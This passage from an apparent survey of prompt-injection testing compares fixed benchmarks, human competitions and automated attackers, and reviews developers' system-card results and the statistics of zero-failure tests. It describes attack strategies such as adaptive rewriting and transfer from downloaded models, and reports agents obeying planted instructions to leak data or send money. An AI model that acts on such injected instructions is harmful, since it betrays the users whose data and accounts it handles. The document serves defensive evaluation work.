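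The remaining defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed 2% of the time against fixed attacks and 96% of the time against adaptive ones. StruQ, which trains a model to take instructions from only one channel, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, a detector that relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know. The two jailbreak defences failed at least 96% of the time.

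These figures compare one standard attack with the best of up to 800 tries, so some of the gap comes from more attempts rather than better attacks. They are also a poor basis for ranking the twelve defences, which were not all tested on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because rewriting that text can't change the plan. Their result therefore applies to defences that rely on a model's judgement, not to deterministic safeguards.

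As a group, people did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. That comparison favours the participants, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

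### A public competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that compared models instead of defences. The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest, which had $40,000 in prizes, with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered agents for tool use, coding and operating a computer. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

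The attempt-level success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low next to those of Nasr and colleagues because the denominator includes every draft by every participant, including beginners, and because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if it was covert. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, but only around half of those also met the requirements for its reply.

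Participants still found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The competition had no fixed-attack test to compare these rates with. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in older benchmarks had already stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Most of the competition's models were from that generation or later, and people still successfully attacked all of them.

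Like the older attacks, the competition's own attacks have since become much less effective. Researchers now replay them as a benchmark, and Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is an improvement, but developers have had time to study these attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the data on its own models.

### Injections from live websites

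Test authors write most benchmark attacks themselves, and these may differ from the ones criminals and pranksters put on the web. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, built a test of 38,675 pages. About five-sixths of the pages carry an injection found on a live website, with its wording unchanged and private details elsewhere on the page replaced.

The adaptive test ran seven agents on each of 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, one LLM examined what the agent had done, another rewrote the injection, and the program reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The last column of the table covers only goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting, rather than give a wrong answer.

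| Model behind the agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
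| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The fixed test understated the risk and also produced a misleading ranking, which made it a poor basis for choosing a model. Against the original injections, Kimi K2 tied for second place, but it came last after the attacks were adapted. Claude Sonnet 5 initially ranked in the middle but was the most resistant to the adapted attacks by a wide margin.

Chen and colleagues then put a detector in front of the agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They had trained the detector on other pages from the same collection, so it was well prepared for the original injections and blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried them. It cut the attack success rate on the first attempt by about two-thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%, but cut the rate within 64 attempts by only a tenth, from 93.55% to 84.18%. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed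 from 97.85% to 91.21%. A company that measured only the first attempt would have overestimated how much protection it gained in return for this drop in completed tasks.

### Automated attackers in late 2026

AUTOPI is one of the newest automated attackers. Most others aim for the highest possible success rate and tend to reuse a few techniques that work. Damianakis and Psounis built AUTOPI to try many different techniques. It works through a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 variants, and has an LLM write an attack of each kind for the scenario being tested. It then reworks the attacks that fail.

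They compared it with three other public attackers on AgentDojo. Each got about the same amount of computing, including any advance training, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The target was an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

- The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios.
- AUTOPI succeeded in 42.9% when it worked through the whole catalogue, and in 68.2% when it only kept rewriting the fixed attack.
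- PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies prepared beforehand, succeeded in 57.3%.
- Climbing the Hill, an attacker model trained by trial and error on other targets, succeeded in 84.1%.
- AutoDojo can't run on the office suite. On the other three it reached 62.2%, against 86.9% for AUTOPI's rewriting strategy.

The ranking changes when the methods are compared by how many techniques worked at least once. In longer runs, AUTOPI's full sweep succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill succeeded with 21, although it broke about twice as many scenarios. The success rate measures how easily an agent fails, but a developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know the full range of techniques that work, because training against 21 of them leaves the others unaddressed.

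Claude Haiku 5.5 was a much harder target. The fixed attack worked in 4 of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 6 (6.2%), with hundreds of attempts at each scenario. For this model, the fixed test understated the adaptive result by only two scenarios.

The model may be robust, or the attackers may have been too weak, since the LLM that wrote AUTOPI's attacks was the same mid-sized Qwen model that had served as the easier target. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, offer some support for the second explanation. Their attacker is a group of agents that work in parallel and share notes on what they have tried. It reliably got models to follow planted instructions, even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and every target became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. However, the task was made easier by planting an instruction that asked for a harmless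 tool call unrelated to the user's request, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful actions would not refuse it on those grounds. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safeguards that Google places around its Gemini models.

A low attack success rate in an adaptive test is therefore more informative the stronger the attacker was. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an adaptive attacker, which never got a first success to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

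### Does the adaptive attacker have unrealistic advantages?

Another reason *RAISED* limits its claims to fixed attacks is that an attacker who can repeatedly query a particular defended model has an extra capability. A defence that stops attacks written in advance may not withstand an attacker with that capability.

Many adaptive tests give the attacker a lot of information. In the Gray Swan competition, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. AUTOPI is given the user's request and a record of every failed run. Damianakis and Psounis accept that real attackers rarely know so much and that they risk getting caught each time they fail. Most of the injections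 that Chen and colleagues found on real websites failed, which might suggest that actual attackers are far less capable.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because Perplexity's browser agent found those pages with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so the collection lacks injections subtle enough to escape both. The people who wrote the injections it did find also had no particular reason to tune them to these seven agents.

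The number of attempts is also more realistic than it sounds. The agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed in 78.91% of tasks within eight attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search program that Nasr and colleagues used needed a median of 13 queries, and a stranger can easily send 13 emails to an inbox. The program could also succeed without knowing how the defence worked. Against MELON on one Llama model, its success rate was 76% without that knowledge and 95% with full knowledge.

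A stranger who attacks an email assistant gets no feedback from it, because the assistant doesn't report back to the sender. But if the assistant is a commercial product, they can subscribe to it, fill an inbox of their own and practise there until an attack works. The victim then receives only the finished email. If they can't get the same product, they can practise on another model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't written for.

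Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, its own account of the contest, also notes this asymmetry. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These figures may be somewhat high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next.

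An attacker can practise on a downloaded model without limit and unobserved. The attacks they develop there can work against applications built on less robust models, but seem to be of little use against a model like Claude Opus 4.5. To attack a model that strong, they have to practise on one of similar strength, which usually means going through the developer's servers, where someone may notice.

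### What each kind of test is good for

| | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Low: one run per scenario | Only what its authors knew when they compiled it | High |
| Human competition | High: prizes, organisers and weeks of work | Can turn up new kinds of attack, but effort is uneven | Low |
| Automated attacker | Moderate: hundreds of runs per scenario | Depends on the attacker, and may be narrow | High if its code and models are public |

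Running one fixed attack on all of AgentDojo takes 949 agent runs, while AUTOPI's full sweep took about 305,000 runs and 96 hours on a single graphics processor or the equivalent. A company can run a sweep that large before a launch, but perhaps not after every small change.

A competition is hard to repeat under the same conditions, even with the money to run it again. In the one that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 23.8% when PromptGuard screened the same agent's input. PromptGuard can only block text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, the two challenges drew different people, or the same people with more practice.

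Automated attacks should be easier to rerun, but Kurakin and colleagues note that most developers keep their attackers private for fear of misuse, so outsiders can't run them on a new model. AUTOPI released its code and found three other public attackers for comparison.

A fixed set of attacks is useful for catching regressions. If an update makes the inbox assistant vulnerable to an attack that the previous version resisted, replaying the old emails will reveal this quickly and with little effort. A high attack success rate is also solid evidence of a weakness, since the attacks are already public, but a low rate shows only that the assistant resists those particular emails.

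An automated attacker is useful for answering questions about a specific deployed configuration, such as how quickly success rises with the number of attempts or how much a new detector slows an attacker down. Human testers are most valuable once the automated attacker has stopped finding anything, because they may think of an approach nobody has programmed. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them exactly which defences are in place, so that they can attack the system instead of working out what protects it.

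## What have AI developers' published tests shown?

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. A company building on the model can read the card before running its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of several kinds of agent, with and without safeguards. No attack succeeded in one test, while more than half of attempts succeeded in another.

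### One model, five tests

Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.1, for everyone. Fable 5.1 has stricter classifiers that block help with hacking and dangerous biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with fallbacks switched on because most customers will use it that way.

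One of the tests is Gray Swan's benchmark, which reuses attacks from the firm's public competitions. In its 37 scenarios, an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through the graphical interface, and an attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. It then ran them against Fable 5.1 with no safeguards designed for prompt injection. The attack success rate was 0.1% on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts.

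These percentages are based on very few failures. Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs. If the runs were split equally among the scenarios, about 193 each, and the five failures were in five different scenarios, then 15 runs picked at random from one of those five would include its failure 7.8% of the time. The chance is zero for the other 32 scenarios, so the average over all 37 is 1.05%, which agrees with the published figure.

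For coding agents, Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against the new models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Another Shade test covers agents that operate a computer, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts per scenario.

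Anthropic built the browser test itself. It has 110 environments that never appear in the model's training, with 10 attempts at each. The attacks come from professional testers, who first developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% of attempts, 1.0% within 15 | |
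| Coding, first Shade attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

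The safeguards in the last column are detection probes, which check tool outputs for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also turned on the other part of its "auto mode", a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

### Why do the results differ so much?

In the Gray Swan benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The stronger Shade attacker, which also targets coding agents, succeeded in more than half of its single attempts. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for other models, so it measures how Fable 5.1 copes with known attacks. Shade had practised on the same tasks used in the test, so its result shows how the model copes with an attacker who has prepared for a particular job.

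Anthropic describes Shade's threat model as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually know less and risk detection with every attempt. That risk matters less for the stronger attacker, because if 57% of attempts succeed, most attackers need only one or two. Shade's unrealistic advantage is that it has practiced on the test scenarios. Real attackers would find it harder to practice like this against a company's private system than against a publicly sold product.

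The probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's successes, but the number of vulnerable scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. Shade made 8,000 attempts, 200 per scenario, and about 1,000 of them (12.80%) still succeeded. The drop in the attempt-level rate is more relevant to a company whose attacker gets one try, while the 36 scenarios matter more if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

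The agent faced easier conditions in the browser test, where the result was 0%. It had its full safeguards, the attacker had 10 attempts instead of 200, and nobody revised the attacks for Fable 5.1. The agent did encounter the injection every time, because Anthropic chose environments where it would.

Results for one kind of agent are also a poor guide to results for another. In February, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, by contrast, Shade did far better against coding agents than against agents that operate a computer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, computer use was still Fable 5.1's weakest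 area, with an attack success rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts.

The developer of the inbox assistant would probably look for the results on tool use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 for tool use was 0.0% within 15 attempts. This figure comes entirely from fixed attacks, because the Shade tests cover only coding and computer use. The coding result on Gray Swan's benchmark was almost as good, but it did not show what a trained attacker could do.

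### The model that answers

In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and no attack succeeded in those. Since the overall success rate was 56.87%, attacks must have succeeded in roughly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

The 56.87% figure therefore accurately measures the product, which is what customers and attackers both deal with, so it is the right figure for a company that uses Fable 5.1. Because it is a misleading measure of the model, it would be the wrong figure for judging whether Anthropic's newer training works.

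The fallback also explains why Fable 5.1 did unexpectedly badly against the first Shade attacker. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% on Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% on Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and again none of those attacks succeeded.

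These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own. It answered only requests that the hacking classifier had let through, and attacks that don't look like hacking may also be easier to resist. Gray Swan had trained the first Shade attacker against earlier Claude models, so that attacker may have missed weaknesses that are new in Fable 5.1. Some attacks also succeeded against Fable 5.1 directly, including four of the five on Gray Swan's benchmark and one of the two in the computer-use test.

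The browser test without safeguards gives a better comparison, because some attacks succeeded against both Fable 5.1 and the older fallback models. The older models answered about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model answered and just under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 did. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.06% for the fallback and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, perhaps because the attacks were too weak to reveal a difference.

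Anthropic added the hacking classifier to stop people from misusing the model, but in these tests it increased the risk of prompt injection by passing work to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until then, a company that uses Fable 5.1 needs to know how often its requests fall back. Fallbacks may be frequent in a coding tool that handles security bugs and rare in an email assistant. Organisations with access to Mythos 5.1 may see fewer fallbacks because its classifiers are more permissive, but Anthropic ran these tests on Fable 5.1.

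### A mislabelled setting

Claude models can generate intermediate reasoning, called "thinking", before they answer. Customers can switch this off for some models, so Anthropic reports results both ways. In the September card, Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan's runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models in earlier cards had used thinking. Anthropic had changed the default in its API, and the test software didn't specify the setting, so it used the new default. Gray Swan found the error itself, and the September results use the correct settings.

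In the corrected results for the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it. Before the correction, both columns contained results for the model with thinking on, so a company that had turned thinking off to save time or money was relying on results for a safer configuration than its own.

Thinking doesn't always help. In coding tests with the stronger Shade attacker, it cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate against Opus 5 was slightly higher with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%). The effect has to be measured for each model and task.

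A mistake like this is easy to make because nobody changed the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a similar one. Nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because the first runs had been misconfigured. Both companies published their corrections, but a customer who had saved an original card would not see the correction. Such errors are easier to find when the test record lists the exact settings the software used, and not only those the tester intended.

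### A higher rate for the same model

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a failure rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, the model's rate was 4.8%, but the benchmark had changed in the meantime, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become weaker.

Nine of the 37 scenarios and 670 of the 1,804 attacks were new. Gray Swan's attacks often work better against the models people targeted in its competitions, which makes those models look worse than others. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some of its older models, which made more of the competition data usable. The September results were also the first to include fallbacks.

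Anthropic doesn't report how much each of these changes affected Opus 5. For Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, the fallback made little difference on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause. If so, the lower July figure partly reflected an easier test.

Comparing the two cards directly also understates the newer model's improvement. On the September version of the benchmark, which was run on both models, the rate fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, nearly a factor of five. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the 2.0% reported for Opus 5 in July suggests that the risk only halved.

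Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. The new version has faster output and a lower price, so customers have good reason to switch. Its system card also has a section on prompt injection, according to a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The September figures do not automatically apply to Fable 5.2, so a company that switches has to start again from the new card and check which fallback models and which version of the benchmark it covers.

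### Has Opus 5 solved prompt injection in browsers?

In Anthropic's September results for Opus 5 in browsers, none of the 1,100 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Without injection safeguards, 2.09% succeeded, and 7 of the 110 scenarios had at least one success. The model alone has therefore not solved prompt injection in browsers, even against attacks that testers wrote for an older model. The claim that Opus 5 "may have solved" it is much stronger than these results support.

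The other tests support the same conclusion. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four Claude models with thinking on and no injection safeguards.

| Model | Coding, first Shade attacker | Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
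| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Opus 5 came second against the first coding attacker and last against the stronger one. A good result against one attacker is weak evidence of how a model will do against another, and there is no reason to think browsers are an exception.

Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test, but its failure rate rose from about 2% to about 31% in the adaptive browser test by Chen and colleagues. The agent in the adaptive test did not have Anthropic's auto mode, so this result doesn't contradict the zeros in Anthropic's test. It is still a reason to be wary of low failure rates in browser tests that use unrevised attacks.

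Anthropic's results show only that Opus 5, running in the company's Claude Cowork product with auto mode on, withstood 10 attempts at each of 110 prepared attacks. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume the same result from the model alone. It would need comparable safeguards and its own tests of them.

A company's best choice of model can also change once safeguards are on, because the same safeguard may help some models much more than others. Without probes, Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant to the stronger coding attacker. With probes, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 12.80%, followed by Sonnet 5 at 15.76% and Opus 5 at 18.21%. The probes removed four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resists most of the attacks that the probes can detect.

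### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the Fable 5.1 card appeared. Its main prompt-injection test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% of indirect attacks for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic noted in its article on the GPT-5.6 results, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

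OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the test partly measures how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker. For its fixed-prompt jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It doesn't describe a similar split for prompt injection, where a result against such an attacker would be just as useful.

Gray Swan's benchmark provides some outside evidence. On 1,810 attacks, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is substantial, but much smaller than the eighteenfold drop in failures against GPT-Red. The two results would not be expected to match, because the GPT-Red figure is an average over single attempts and Gray Swan's allows 15.

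OpenAI's card reports another relevant test in its section on alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what its developers and users intend. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. This is close to an indirect prompt injection, because the agent had no reason to obey whoever had written the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. But this is Sol's worst result, and it does not appear in the card's prompt-injection section, which gives 3.77% and 27.0% for the same model.

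### Comparing developers

Gray Swan's benchmark is the only test here that has been run on models from different developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a version based on Gray Swan's competitions from the first half of 2026.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers and fallbacks, but none specific to injection |
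| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic | The same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI | OpenAI's safeguards on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic | Whatever Google's public service includes |

The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is probably real, because the attack sets are almost the same size and come from the same competitions, and the difference in safeguards should have favoured Astra. The size of the gap under identical conditions is unknown. Astra's 8.5% and Gemini's 9.2% are too close to rank because the attack sets and safeguards differed slightly. Anthropic writes that most of the other developers' models it compared had rates between 24% and 53%. At least one of these, Qwen 3.8, was not tested on the computer-use part, where Fable 5.1 did worst, so its average covers a different set of tasks.

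Comparing results from the developers' own tests would be seriously misleading, because the tests use different attackers and different tasks. Fable 5.1 did better than OpenAI's Astra on the shared benchmark, but a buyer who compared Astra's 0.21% against GPT-Red with Fable 5.1's 56.87% against the stronger Shade attacker would conclude that Astra is hundreds of times safer. A developer that uses a stronger attacker and publishes the result will look worse for it.

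The table's figure for Google, 9.2%, comes from a competitor's system card. It can't be compared directly with the rates below 1% that Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported for recent Gemini models, because the 9.2% covers newer attacks, with 15 attempts allowed.

Meta publishes CyberSecEval 4, but its prompt-injection part alters the system prompt, so a score on it doesn't measure resistance to a hostile email or web page. A buyer can't place Meta's models in the table above until they have been tested on Gray Swan's current benchmark or a similar shared test.

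### Tests by the seller

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they are testing, and they decide which tests to run, which to retire and which results to put first. Even sensible decisions of this kind can make the models look better. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Anthropic itself judged that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios, and it may well be right. Gray Swan is an outside firm, but it works with both companies and supplies the attacker that one of them uses in its tests.

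However, Anthropic published the 56.87% figure, explained that its own fallback was responsible and announced that the stronger attacker will be its main coding test. It also disclosed an error that outside readers could hardly have found. A company interested only in good publicity would have kept using the weaker attacker. These results, especially those that count against the publisher, deserve more trust than a bare statement that a model is robust.

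Developers are more selective in their summaries. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The summary of the September card calls the next version Anthropic's most robust model so far on the same benchmark. It omits that a stronger attacker succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios, a result reported only in the tables some 80 pages later.

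## What does a low or zero success rate establish?

In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, all 1,100 attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 failed. A product that occasionally lets an attack through could easily have produced the same 0% success rate. Surgeons faced this problem in the 1990s, when some reported a series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication nobody has seen yet can still happen, and recommended a simple formula for estimating how common it might be.

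### The rule of three

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The probability that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend when n is above 30.

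No attack succeeded in any of the browser test's 110 scenarios. The 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/110), or about 2.7%. If Fable 5.1 really failed in 2.7% of scenarios like these, one such test in twenty would still record no successful attacks. Some statisticians use a stricter cut-off of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.3%, or roughly 3.7 divided by the number of scenarios. The usual margin of error isn't useful here because it is zero when no attack succeeds.

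The limit falls slowly as the test grows. In July, according to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which gives a limit of 2.3%. A tester needs 299 scenarios without a successful attack to get the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

The zero still shows that the safeguards stopped some attacks, because attacks succeeded in 10 of the same 110 scenarios without them. But the test can't distinguish a product that never fails from one that fails in 1% of scenarios.

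### Why not count all 1,100 attempts?

Each scenario had 10 attempts, all with the same web page, user's task and attacker's goal, so an agent that resists one attempt will probably resist the others too. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent trials would ignore this and give a limit of about 0.27%, ten times lower.

The results without safeguards show how strong this effect is. Anthropic recorded 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, in 10 different scenarios. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the 29 successes would have been spread across about 26 scenarios.

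A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. The 1,100 attempts count in full if ρ is 0 and as only 110 if ρ is 1. Here ρ was between 0.2 and 0.7, depending on how the 29 successes were distributed over the 10 scenarios. The 1,100 attempts were therefore equivalent to roughly 150 to 400 independent ones, which would put the limit between 0.75% and 2%.

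That estimate assumes that successes cluster as much with the safeguards on, and a test with no successes can't confirm this. The 2.7% limit doesn't depend on that assumption. It also covers the attempt-level rate, because the share of attempts that succeed can't be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one success.

Low rates above zero also need careful interpretation. In the computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. This 0.07% rate is less precise than it looks because the test had only 14 scenarios, and the successes were in two of them. The upper 95% limit on the share of such scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is about 39%. All five successes against Opus 5 were in a single scenario, and Anthropic writes that the difference between the two models is "not distinguishable from noise".

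The scenarios may also resemble one another. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that evaluation data is usually nested, with repeated runs grouped by question, questions by topic and topics by broader field. It adds that common statistical methods often overlook this. If one tester wrote 20 of the browser scenarios around the same imitation shop, even 110 would be too high a count of independent scenarios.

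### What happens when the attacker tries again?

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, show how inaccurate this formula can be. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) transcribed Anthropic's chart of success rates for five models at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The attacks come from a Gray Swan benchmark that contains direct injections and jailbreaks as well as indirect injections, so these are not rates for hostile emails alone.

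| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, formula | 10 attempts, observed | 100 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

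The formula overestimates the rate in every row because, as in the invented inbox test, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The easy ones fail within the first few attempts, and further successes against them don't raise the rate. The hard ones may withstand all 100 attempts.

Dividing the scenarios into two groups reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The attack success rate would then be 4.7% on one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100.

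Other splits fit equally well, so these figures don't show that 37% of scenarios are safe. If each attempt at those scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the overall success rate within 100 attempts would hardly change, but the rate within 10,000 would reach about 86%. A curve that seems to level off at 63% may still be rising, but too slowly for a test of 100 attempts to detect.

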